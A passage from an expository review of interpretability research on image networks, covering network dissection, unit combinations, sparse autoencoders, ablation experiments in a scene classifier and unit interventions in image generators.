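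The measures disagree because they use different parts of the data. Precision uses only a unit's top 60 photographs. CCMAS uses averages, and many units give zero for most photographs, which distorts those averages. A unit that responds to a single photograph of a class and to nothing else gets a perfect CCMAS of 1. One unit in fc7 had a CCMAS of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top photographs was the orangutan.

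Synthetic inputs did no better. For each unit, Gale and colleagues used an image generator to make 100 pictures that strongly activated it, and asked people whether the pictures had an object in common. At least 80% of the viewers said yes for 4% of the conv5 units and 3% of the fc6 units, compared with 59% of the output units, each of which is trained to respond to one class. For those conv5 units, the object people named matched the class of the unit's most activating photograph only about a third of the time.

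They also checked units that Zhou and colleagues' dissection had labelled "bus", using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them in bus classes. In a VGG-16 trained on Places365, the two units with the highest IoU for buses (0.15 each) responded to 99% of the buses, but also to 64% and 49% of the other photographs. About half of the 100 photographs that most activated each unit were not in a bus class. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for buses had no buses among its top 100 photographs.

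Defenders of dissection have several replies. The first is that rarity counts against the Monarch unit, as it did against the airplane unit. Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the photographs above unit 1199's best threshold show something other than a Monarch. But only 0.17% of all the photographs show Monarchs. A unit that exceeded its threshold on 92% of those and 10% of the rest would also have an informedness of 0.82, yet about 98% of the photographs above its threshold would show something else. If half of all the photographs showed Monarchs, that share would fall to about 10%.

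Informedness equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, and balanced accuracy is the measure used in the 2020 dissection paper. The 85.6% that Bau and colleagues report for their airplane unit is an informedness of 0.71, lower than the Monarch unit's 0.82. So the two groups interpret much the same measure in opposite ways. Also, a network dissection label only identifies the concept that a unit's active region overlaps best. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a response to a bus in the background of a street scene may count as a false alarm.

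Ablation provides the other argument that single units are detectors, because removing selective units lowers accuracy on particular classes. Gale and colleagues accept that result but reply that a unit can matter to a class by responding to a feature that is merely more common there. They also concede that what counts as a "detector" is a question of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit responds to more than half of the images in the class, and more than half of the images it responds to belong to the class. None of the units they examined comes near this standard, which is very hard to meet because each class is rare among the images.

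### Weighing all the units in a layer

A unit that responds to something only loosely tied to a concept may still help to identify it, if other units supply the rest. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much the other units add. They started from the same thresholded activation maps as network dissection, but gave every unit in the layer a weight and added them up:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[A_k(x) > T_k\big]\Big)$$

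At each position of image $x$, the bracket is 1 if the activation of unit $k$ exceeds its threshold $T_k$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_k$ is how much unit $k$ counts for the concept, or against it if the weight is negative. The function $\sigma$ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, and the position belongs to the predicted region if this value exceeds one half. If one unit has weight 1 and all the others have weight 0, the method is the same as network dissection, apart from the rescaling by $\sigma$.

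Fong and Vedaldi learned a separate set of weights for combining units for each of the 682 Broden concepts that have outlines. They also picked the best single unit for each concept on the same training images, then compared it with the combination on held-out images. The combination did at least as well as the best unit for 92% of concepts in AlexNet's first layer and 76% in conv5. Even for colours, combinations outperformed single units by up to four times. When the task was only to tell whether a photograph contained the concept, the combination matched or beat the best unit for 85% to 90% of concepts, depending on the layer.

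Most of the exceptions were concepts with too few examples to learn from. In conv5, 103 of the 133 failures on the photograph-level task had at most 20 positive training examples. Very small objects were also difficult, because the later maps are too coarse to outline them.

Part of the layer is enough to outline or detect a concept, however. Fong and Vedaldi kept only the units with the largest weights in conv5, relearned the weights for those, and looked for the number of units at which performance stopped improving. About 8 of the 256 units were enough to outline materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Judging whether a concept was present took about 15 units for scenes and about 50 for most other categories.

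A single unit can also represent several concepts. Unit 66 in conv5, for example, responds to the torsos of sheep, cows and horses. In the outlining task, about 15% of first-layer units were each the best unit for at least 20 concepts. Some sharing is unavoidable in that layer, since 682 concepts divided among 64 units average nearly 11 per unit. In every later layer, a substantial share of units were not the best for any concept, so the concepts were concentrated on the remaining units.

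Combinations of units did five to six times as well as the best single unit in self-supervised networks, compared with two to four times in networks trained on labels. Some of the objects that seemed to be missing from self-supervised networks in the 2017 comparison, where they had few object detectors, may therefore have been represented across several units.

In conv5, units with higher IoU for a concept still tended to get larger weights, with a significant correlation for 82% of concepts. The weights can also be used as vectors to compare concepts, which places "dog" closest to "cat" and "horse". *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews more than thirty methods that tie a concept to a vector or subspace in this way, and treats network dissection as the case restricted to single units. In all the methods that learn from labelled examples, weights that detect a concept well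 show that the layer contains enough information to find it, but the network's own later layers may never combine the units like that.

### Formulas for single units

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) started from the unit instead of the concept. It joined Broden labels with AND, OR and NOT, so a unit's label can be a formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A formula marks a set of pixels just as a single concept does, so the IoU calculation stays the same.

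Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, 30 of them on skyscrapers and 30 on lighthouses, and each concept covers 100 pixels. Either label alone has an intersection over union of 30/170, or 0.18. "Skyscraper OR lighthouse" covers 200 pixels and overlaps the unit on 60, so its score is 60/240, or 0.25.

Trying every formula is infeasible. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that it would take $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations in the original setting. Mu and Andreas instead used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas so far, extends each with one more concept, scores the results and repeats. This can discard the beginning of the best formula if that part scores badly on its own. The 2025 paper aims to fix this with a method that is guaranteed to find the best formula.

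For the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of this increase is automatic, because a search over longer formulas includes the shorter ones. Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units. In 69% of the units, the concepts were related in meaning or at least in appearance. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded strongly to several unrelated concepts.

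That split depends on the researchers' own reading and on Broden's vocabulary. Fong and Vedaldi's torso unit might be labelled "sheep OR cow OR horse" because the dataset has no name for the single concept behind the list. Less obvious lists may also have a common element, so 31% could be too high. It could also be too low, because the formulas cover only a unit's strongest responses, as La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. Their method sorts a unit's activations into several ranges and finds a formula for each. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* instead lets the user add concepts to the vocabulary or remove them after seeing the first formulas.

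Two recent methods split polysemantic units into parts. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) replaces such a unit with several, each of which responds to one of its concepts. *DUNE* (2026) collects the images that excite the unit strongly, calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to each response, and clusters these patterns of contribution. Each cluster becomes a subunit that takes its input from its own group of earlier units. The subunits divide the original weights among them, so their responses add up exactly to the original response and the network's output doesn't change. Neither method needs labelled images, but both start from one unit at a time, so they don't address concepts spread over many units.

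### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders find combinations of units that represent concepts without needing labels for those concepts, as Net2Vec does. The method is based on the idea that a layer represents more concepts than it has units, each as its own direction in activation space, and that any one image contains only a few of them. If so, training the autoencoder, a small network, to reconstruct each activation from a few directions should recover the concepts.

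Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, write the encoder and decoder as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{T}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}^{T}z + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of a layer's activations at one position, or for a whole image, and $b$ is a learned constant. The encoder turns $x$ into a longer list $z$, with one number for each sparse autoencoder feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's number by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{dec}^{T}$, and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

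$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total size of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the $K$ largest values in $z$.

For example, suppose a layer has two units and an autoencoder has three features, whose directions are (1, 0) for stripes, (0, 1) for grass and (0.6, 0.8) for parrots. The encoder multiplies $x$ by the same directions, with $b = 0$ and $K = 1$.

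- A photograph of stripes gives $x = (2, 0)$. The features score 2, 0 and 1.2. Only stripes survives, and the decoder returns (2, 0) exactly.
- A photograph of a parrot gives $x = (3, 4)$. The scores are 3, 4 and 5. Only the parrot feature survives, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).
- A photograph with $x = (1, 2)$ scores 1, 2 and 2.2. The parrot feature wins again, but the decoder returns (1.32, 1.76), which is a little off.

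The first unit responds to both stripes and parrots, so it looks polysemantic, while each feature represents one concept. The last photograph shows that a strict sparsity rule loses any information the chosen features can't express.

Pach and colleagues trained autoencoders on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs. They scored each feature or unit by the average similarity of pairs of images, as judged by a separate vision network, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activated it strongly. The best original unit in each layer they tested scored 0.01. In autoencoders with no more features than the layer had units, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and type of autoencoder. In CLIP's last layer, about 90% of the features scored higher than the original units when there were equal numbers of each, so the gain doesn't come only from having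 more features to choose from.

To check the score, people answered 1,000 questions, each showing the 16 top images for each of two units or features and asking which set was more focused on one thing. They agreed with the score 79% of the time, rising to 93.5% when the two scores were far apart. The check again used only top images, so it can't show whether a feature responds weakly to many other things. The reconstructions are also incomplete. They captured 66.8% of the variation in the activations with 20 active features, and only 31.3% with one.

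In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested the features of DINOv2, a transformer that learns without labels, against the category tree behind ImageNet. For each feature they took the classes that activate it, found the smallest category that contains them all, and calculated how much of that category the feature covers. Of 491,520 features across all 40 layers, only 479, or about one in a thousand, covered more than 99% of their category, including those for whales, woodwind instruments and warships. By comparison, 6 of the same number of random directions did, and none of the 61,440 original units.

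Pach and colleagues also tested the effects of changing features. They fed CLIP's output to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and set the feature for knives to a negative value. LLaVA's description of a cutting board gradually stopped mentioning the knives but kept the strawberries. This shows that a later network responds to the feature's direction, which Net2Vec's weights do not show. Other researchers have since built whole circuits from such features.

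### Why unit axes still beat random ones

These results are consistent with the rotation experiment, because Bau and colleagues compared units only with random mixtures, while Net2Vec and sparse autoencoders search for good mixtures.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, trace the units' advantage to ReLU, which acts on each unit separately. If two units have values (3, −1), applying ReLU and then rotating by 90° counterclockwise gives (0, 3). Rotating first gives (1, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged. A network with ReLU therefore can't rotate its activations freely and compensate later. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the only invertible linear changes that give the same result before or after ReLU are those that reorder the units or rescale them by positive amounts. The unit axes therefore have a special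 role in the network's computation.

They then repeated the rotation test on a ResNet-50, where rotation lowered the share of interpretable units. Rotation did not lower the share in a modified ResNet-50 or a ConvNeXt, neither of which had an activation function at the point they tested. The AlexNet result therefore holds for layers that end in ReLU but may not hold elsewhere. Transformers pass information from layer to layer along a running total with no activation function applied to it, which may be why the original units did so badly in the tests on CLIP and DINOv2. For those networks, there is much less reason to name hidden dimensions one at a time than there was for AlexNet.

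### Concepts that need several dimensions

Sparse autoencoders still assume that each concept is a single direction, present in an image to a greater or lesser degree. Some concepts vary in other ways; for example, a curve can point at any angle, and light can come from any side. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that networks represent such concepts as curved surfaces of a few dimensions, and that an autoencoder represents each surface with many features, each covering one patch. Two autoencoders can then divide the same surface differently, which would explain why repeated training runs find different features. The paper's evidence comes mostly from language models and artificial data.

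*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to vision. Its autoencoders group the directions into blocks, and the sparsity rule limits the number of active blocks instead of active directions. The values inside an active block can vary freely. Their overall size shows how strongly the concept is present, and their pattern shows which version of it is there.

On DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest description of the activations at a fixed accuracy. This is partly because identifying a block takes fewer bits than identifying each of its directions separately. Choosing one of eight three-direction blocks takes 3 bits, while choosing any 3 of the 24 directions takes about 11. In a more direct test, blocks could have up to 16 dimensions, but they used about three on average regardless of the maximum size.

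InceptionV1, an older ImageNet classifier, has units that respond to curves, each over a narrow range of angles. Fel and colleagues tested these units with synthetic curves drawn at every angle. Ordinary sparse autoencoder features filled most of the gaps between the units, but each feature also covered only a limited range. A single block responded to curves at every angle. As the curve turned through a full circle, 59% of the variation in the block's response completed one cycle and another 18% completed two. The two-cycle part has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which fits the earlier finding that some curve units respond to both.

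They also rendered twelve 3D models with the sun in different positions and searched DINOv3's blocks for any that varied with the lighting. The strength of one block tracked the amount of sunlight on the object at every height of the sun, and another tracked the cast shadows, whatever the object was. Broden has no label for either, so network dissection could not have named them, and it would have been hard to separate the light from the objects it falls on with photographs alone.

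Fel and colleagues tested blocks on artificial activations that they built to fit their own assumption, by adding up curved surfaces. Blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each surface, compared with 53% for an ordinary autoencoder. This is weaker evidence for blocks, because it mainly shows that the method works when the assumption is true. Fel and colleagues offer blocks as one model of how vision networks store concepts, and expect other kinds of data to need other shapes.

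## Switching off groups of units in a scene classifier

A label describes what excites a unit or a mixture of units, but a classifier may contain a unit for snow and not use it. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues tested whether a classifier uses its units by switching off units in the last convolutional layer (conv5_3) of VGG-16, the scene classifier whose units they had labelled. That layer has 512 units, each with a map of 14 by 14 values, and three fully connected layers turn the maps into scores for the 365 scene classes. A photograph can affect the scores only through those 512 maps.

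### One class against the rest

After setting units to zero, Bau and colleagues tested the network on a two-way task for each class, such as separating ski resorts from all other scenes. They again measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall (here, the share of ski resorts that the network correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of other scenes that it correctly rejects). A network that never labels a scene "ski resort" has a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

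VGG-16 normally scores 53% over all 365 classes, where a random guess is right only 0.27% of the time. On the two-way task, 53% is close to chance, so a network with that score can barely recognise the class.

### Ski resorts

The four units whose individual removal most reduced accuracy on the "ski resort" class match snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues removed these four together, then the 20 units with the largest individual effects, and finally all the units except those 20.

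| Units of conv5_3 left working | Ski resorts against the rest (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 4 | 64.0% | not reported |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Four of the 512 units account for more than half of the network's advantage over chance on this class. If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, so that its specificity is close to 1, the first three rows correspond to recall of about 63%, 28% and 7%.

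The loss over all classes is small, at 0.7 percentage points, but it extends beyond ski resorts. It amounts to about 250 of the 36,500 test photographs, and at most 100 of those can be ski resorts. The other affected scenes presumably include some with snow, mountains or trees.

The last row is harder to interpret because, with 492 units silent, the network may label many other scenes as ski resorts. A balanced accuracy of about 77.7% could come from a recall of 55% with hardly any false alarms, or from a recall of 95% with false alarms on 40% of the other photographs, which is more than 14,000 of them. The 20 remaining units carry enough information to favour ski resorts over most other scenes, but the average doesn't show whether the network misses many ski resorts or mislabels many other scenes.

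They also carry a little information about other classes. An accuracy of 2.1% means that about 770 photographs were classified correctly, and at most 100 of these can be ski resorts.

### The other 364 classes

Bau and colleagues repeated the procedure for every class, ranking the units again each time. Removing a class's top 20 units lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average. Keeping only those 20 units lowered it by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

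The small groups of units for different classes overlap. With 365 classes and 20 units listed for each, the average unit among the 512 is on the lists of about 14 classes. Even with only four units listed per class, the average unit is on nearly three lists.

Units that appeared on the top-four lists of many classes matched concepts better, as measured by IoU, than units that appeared on one list or none. A unit for trees can help to identify a forest path, a park or a ski resort, so it makes sense for these classes to share it. The vocabulary may also contribute, since the segmentation model labels common objects, and a unit that serves a single class may respond to something the model has no label for.

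The units important to a class also tended to be more active on photographs of that class. So the classifier seems to recognise a scene mostly by what is in it, and less by what is missing.

Bau's thesis gives the example of a unit that responds to people wearing hats. Removing it lowered accuracy on baseball fields and construction sites, which suggests that the network had been using baseball caps and hard hats to recognise these scenes. Photographs alone can't show whether the hat itself matters, because people who wear these hats also tend to stand in particular poses and places.

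### What an adversarial attack changes

An adversarial attack makes a classifier give a wrong answer by altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice. Bau and colleagues took a photograph that VGG-16 had correctly classified as a ski resort and used a standard optimisation method to find an alteration that changed the answer to "bedroom". They compared the activation maps before and after the attack. The responses of the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees fell, while units for beds, people's heads and sofas became active where the photograph contained none of these things.

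They did the same with 1,000 images and various wrong target classes. Peak activation changed most in the units that had ranked, in the ablations, as most important to the original and target classes.

This is a useful check on the rankings because the attack method does not use them. It changes the pixels directly to alter the final answer. However, the comparison uses the absolute size of the change, which favours units whose activations are already large. Scaling each change by the unit's usual range, or comparing it with the effect of random noise of the same strength, would strengthen the evidence.

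The altered photographs also show that the labels can fail on synthetic images. On natural images, "bed" is a fair description of a unit that responds mostly to beds. But the same unit responds strongly to an attacked photograph that contains no bed, even though the photograph looks exactly like a natural one.

### The dispute over selective units

Two years earlier, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) had seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They measured each unit's class selectivity with the same ratio as CCMAS, applied to the class that excites the unit most. A unit whose average response is 6 for that class and 2 for the others has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. They then removed units one at a time and compared the damage from each removal with the unit's selectivity.

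In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm done by removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that relationship came from the early layers. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing the others. Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that generalised well depended less on individual units. They warned that methods based on highly selective units "may be misleading".

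Zhou, Sun, Bau and colleagues (2018) replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They accepted the result for overall accuracy but measured the loss for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 changes the overall average by only 0.06 points, so it is hard to detect from the average alone.

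Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. A few classes improved slightly when a unit was removed, which is another reason overall accuracy barely changed.

Zhou and colleagues also plotted the selectivity of units against the accuracy lost by removing them, both overall and for the worst-affected class. Removing more selective units caused a smaller overall loss, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but a larger loss for the worst-affected class.

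Almost any removal will look harmful if only the worst-hit of 365 classes is counted, so the size of the largest drop proves little without a comparison. They therefore rotated the layer's axes at random, as in the earlier rotation experiment, and removed one rotated direction at a time. The worst drops were smaller than for the original units in both AlexNet and ResNet-18. This shows that the damage is particular to the units, although its size may still be exaggerated, because they picked the worst-hit class using the same images they used to measure the loss.

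Removing several units lowers accuracy more than removing one. For each class, the researchers removed units one at a time, always choosing the unit whose removal would lower accuracy on that class the most. Accuracy on the class fell by about 28 percentage points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

They also tested whether network dissection scores predict which class a removal will damage most. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets and tested it on two others that had started from different random weights. Given a unit's IoU scores with all the concepts, the classifier correctly identified the most damaged of the 365 classes for 38.7% of units. Concept scores computed from labelled images therefore contain information about what a unit is for, although the classifier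 was wrong for most units.

The two 2018 papers are compatible. Morcos and colleagues noted that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as snow. A snow unit in a scene network may respond to many classes, and so not be very class-selective, but still be essential for recognising ski resorts.

### Selectivity and size of response

A later study, *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022), suggests why selectivity alone predicts so little. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues divided the units of each layer into 16 groups of equal size, based on how much more they responded to a given class than to others and how strongly they responded to images in general. They then removed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all classes.

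In AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. Removing equally selective but less active groups often had very little effect, so an average over all selective units mixes large effects with tiny ones. In AlexNet, removing the most selective and active group in the third convolutional layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. No removal lowered the rank of "junco", a small bird, by more than 60 places, and the layer where removal had the largest effect was near the end of the network.

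Hayne and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognise each class from the values of each group of units. It did well with units that responded more to other classes than to the one it was recognising, but removing those units did not hurt the scene network's performance on that class.

Recent work still finds a gap between what units respond to and whether the network uses them. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) found 36 units that tracked the amount of speckle, a grainy corruption, in the input of a network that reconstructs images. Restoring those units did not improve the reconstruction.

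### Networks trained to avoid selective units

Ablation tests what a finished network relies on, but a network trained differently might have done without the same units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The sum is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. The new part is $\mu_{SI}$, the average class selectivity of the units, computed layer by layer. Training pushes selectivity down when $\alpha$ is negative and up when it is positive.

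They trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as at 0.35, and below that it fell. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when they cut its selectivity by a factor of 20. Even small increases in selectivity lowered accuracy, and at the strongest setting the ResNet-18's accuracy was only about 25%.

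To check whether training had only moved the selectivity from single units into mixtures of units, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the mixture with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell in most layers, so the selectivity had not just moved, but it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Bau and colleagues worked on a late convolutional layer like these, where class information may be easy to read out however a network spreads it over its units.

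These results are consistent with the ski-resort experiment, because one classifier can depend on its snow unit even if another, trained on the same photographs, performs well without one. The importance of selective units also changes during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing them did more damage early in training than later.

### Replacement values

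Some of the drop from 81.4% to 53.5% may occur because zeroing the units gives the later layers unusual input. The unit for trees outputs zero for many photographs, but 20 units for trees, snow and similar things would not normally all output zero for a photograph full of trees and snow.

The usual alternative to setting a unit's activation map to zero is to replace it with its average, but this doesn't always do less damage. In Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, using the average did significantly more damage than using zero.

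*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a component's output with the constant that harms performance least. On language tasks, the usual replacements, including zero and the average, typically did far more damage than the best constant. Most of the damage from those ablations therefore came from the disturbance rather than the loss of the component's information. Nobody seems to have repeated the ski-resort experiment with this method, and language models may be more sensitive to such disturbances than VGG-16.

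There is also evidence that zeroing ranks components by importance roughly correctly. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) estimated how much each component matters by halving its activations, and those estimates also predicted the effects of setting the activations to zero. If odd inputs caused most of the damage from zeroing, halving should have given rather different estimates.

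### Duplicates and compensation

Leavitt and Morcos object that single-unit ablation misses duplicates, since two snow units that can stand in for each other would both rank near the bottom in importance. This probably matters little for the main result in VGG-16, because removing the top 20 units brought most classes close to chance despite any duplicates left in the layer.

The other 492 units may still contain information about ski resorts, but near-chance accuracy means that the existing later layers can't use whatever is there. Retraining can change this. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), a network that had lost about 80% of the units in its most important layers recovered to within 4 percentage points of its original performance after further training.

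Later parts of a network can also react to a removal without retraining. In language models, researchers call this self-repair, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes one way it arises. Suppose an early unit adds 5 to the score of an answer, and a later unit subtracts 2 whenever the early one is active. Removing the early unit also stops the subtraction, so the score drops by only 3, which understates the early unit's contribution.

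*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) removed whole blocks of a recent image network, singly and in combination. As a control, it replaced blocks' outputs with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the blocks had computed. The network compensated for missing blocks, and this compensation depended on the content of the missing block, not only on the size of the disturbance.

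VGG-16 leaves less room for other units to respond when a unit in conv5_3 is removed. The rest of conv5_3 cannot respond, because all its units take their input from the layer before. Only the three fully connected layers come afterwards.

### A single layer

Training can also move information between layers. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout on conv5, which silenced half of its units in each training step. Removing any one of these units afterwards reduced accuracy on individual classes far less, and network dissection found far fewer interpretable units in the layer. But units in conv4, the layer below, became more important to particular classes. Someone who examined only conv5 would conclude that the network had no specialised units.

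The ski-resort experiment is limited in the same way. It does not show how the 20 units get their responses or what the fully connected layers do with them. Finding that out requires ablating units across several layers or analysing the weights between those layers.

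## Switching units on and off in image generators

When Bau and colleagues silenced units in a generator instead of a classifier, they could see what was missing from the picture. In his thesis, Bau compares this to a story by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin, in which a man loses the neurons for his mother and can no longer describe her, though he still talks about the red dress she wore.

### Units that act before the picture exists

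A generator's units activate before the picture exists, so they can't be detecting objects in it. For example, unit 381 of the kitchen generator is active where a lamp shade will appear. Researchers can generate a picture, change some units, and generate it again from the same random numbers. Any difference between the two pictures must come from the change.

These experiments score generated pictures, which limits what the method can test, because a generator doesn't draw everything in the LSUN photographs it was trained on. Many of the church photographs contain people, but Bau found very few people in the church generator's pictures.

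Distorted pictures can also confuse the segmentation model that finds the objects. When Bau, Zhu and colleagues analysed an older, less realistic bedroom generator in *GAN Dissection* (2018), the model labelled some units "sky", "ground" and "building". These labels disappeared after the researchers left out the units whose strongest pictures looked least like photographs.

### Dissecting generated pictures

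The analysis splits the generator in two. The first part, $h$, turns the random numbers $z$ into the activation maps $r$ of one layer, and the second part, $f$, turns $r$ into the picture $x$. Because $f$ uses only $r$, the maps must contain the information about every tree in the picture. The experiments test whether a few units carry most of that information.

The researchers score each unit as they would in a classifier, by the overlap (IoU) between its active region and each segmented concept. The 2018 paper sets a separate threshold for each pair of unit and concept, chosen so that the active region gives the most information about where the concept is, so its IoU scores can't be compared directly with those for classifiers. One unit in a dining-room generator reached an IoU of 0.34 for tables of many colours, shapes and viewpoints. It was one of 31 units in its 512-unit layer that matched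 tables or parts of tables.

Units that matched objects were most common in the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 classifier, but in generators they are most common in the middle layers. The first layer of a living-room generator had almost none, layers 4 to 7 had many, and from layer 10 onwards the units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. In layer 5 of the kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues found 19 units that matched whole objects and 41 that matched parts, such as the tops of chairs.

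They also compared the labels for the 512 units in layer 4 of the living-room generator with people's descriptions of those units. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of these, and most raters accepted 149 of those labels. In the five failures, people had seen only the 20 pictures that activated the unit most, while the program had scored 1,000. One unit's top 20 pictures mostly highlighted sofas, but over the larger sample the unit was mostly active on ceilings.

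### Measuring what a group of units causes

To test a group of units $U$, the researchers generate each picture twice more. In the first version they force the group to zero at chosen positions $P$, which gives the picture $x_a$. In the second they force it to a high value $k$, which gives $x_i$. All the other activations in the layer stay as they were. In the 2018 paper, $k$ is each unit's average activation at positions where the object appears. The average causal effect of the group on an object class $c$ is

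$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

Here $s_c$ is 1 where the segmentation model finds the object and 0 elsewhere, and $\mathbb{E}_{z,P}$ is the average over random pictures and positions. Dividing by how often the object normally appears makes rare and common objects comparable.

Suppose trees normally cover 20% of the tested positions, but 70% when a group of units is forced on and 5% when it is forced to zero. The effect is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, or 3.25 after dividing by 0.20. Insertion added 50 percentage points, while ablation removed 15 and could not have removed more than 20. A group can therefore score well because it can add an object, even if the generator can draw that object without it.

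Testing every group is impossible, since there are about $4 \times 10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units from 512. Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a dial $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the unit alone and 1 forces it completely. With $r$ as the activations at the chosen positions, the partial interventions replace it as follows:

$$\text{ablation: } (1-\alpha) \odot r \qquad \text{insertion: } \alpha \odot k + (1-\alpha) \odot r$$

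The symbol $\odot$ means that each unit's values are multiplied by its own dial setting. Because the dials vary continuously, gradient descent can adjust all 512 together to minimise

$$-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \|\alpha\|_2$$

The second term penalises large settings, which favours a small set of units. The search starts with each unit's setting in proportion to its IoU for the object. Half of the positions it samples already contain the object, and the other half are places where forcing on all the units would create it, so the search takes both removal and insertion into account. The researchers then keep the 20 units with the highest settings.

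### Trees and doors

The best-known result does not use this optimisation. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues ranked the units in layer 4 of the church generator by their IoU with trees and removed the top 20. Over 10,000 random pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%, while buildings stayed the same. The labels from dissection were enough to find units that the generator uses to draw trees. Other units must also contribute, because nearly half of the tree pixels remained.

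Where a tree disappeared, the picture showed the walls and windows of the building behind it. Bau and colleagues concluded that the generator computes more of the scene than it shows. But layer 4 has only 8 by 8 positions, each covering 32 by 32 pixels of the final picture, and the eleven layers after it may instead have filled the gap with a plausible wall only after the tree signal was gone.

To add doors, GAN Dissection forced 20 units to a high value at one position at a time. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size, style and alignment suited the wall, and it worked best where there was already a window. In the sky or on a tree, the same change produced almost nothing.

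To see where the door signal was lost, GAN Dissection (2018) measured how much each later layer changed after the insertion. The effect grew with each layer and peaked at layer 12, but it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. Later layers therefore suppress a door in the wrong place. The paper left open how they do so, because interventions on one layer can't answer that question.

Bau and colleagues also built a painting program on these findings. The user picks a concept, such as "dome", and draws on a generated picture. In the painted area, the program turns on the 20 units with the highest IoU for that concept, or sets them to zero if the user is erasing, and the later layers compute the pixels. In one example, a dome replaced a church's steeple and joined smoothly to the building.

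### Objects that vanish and objects that shrink

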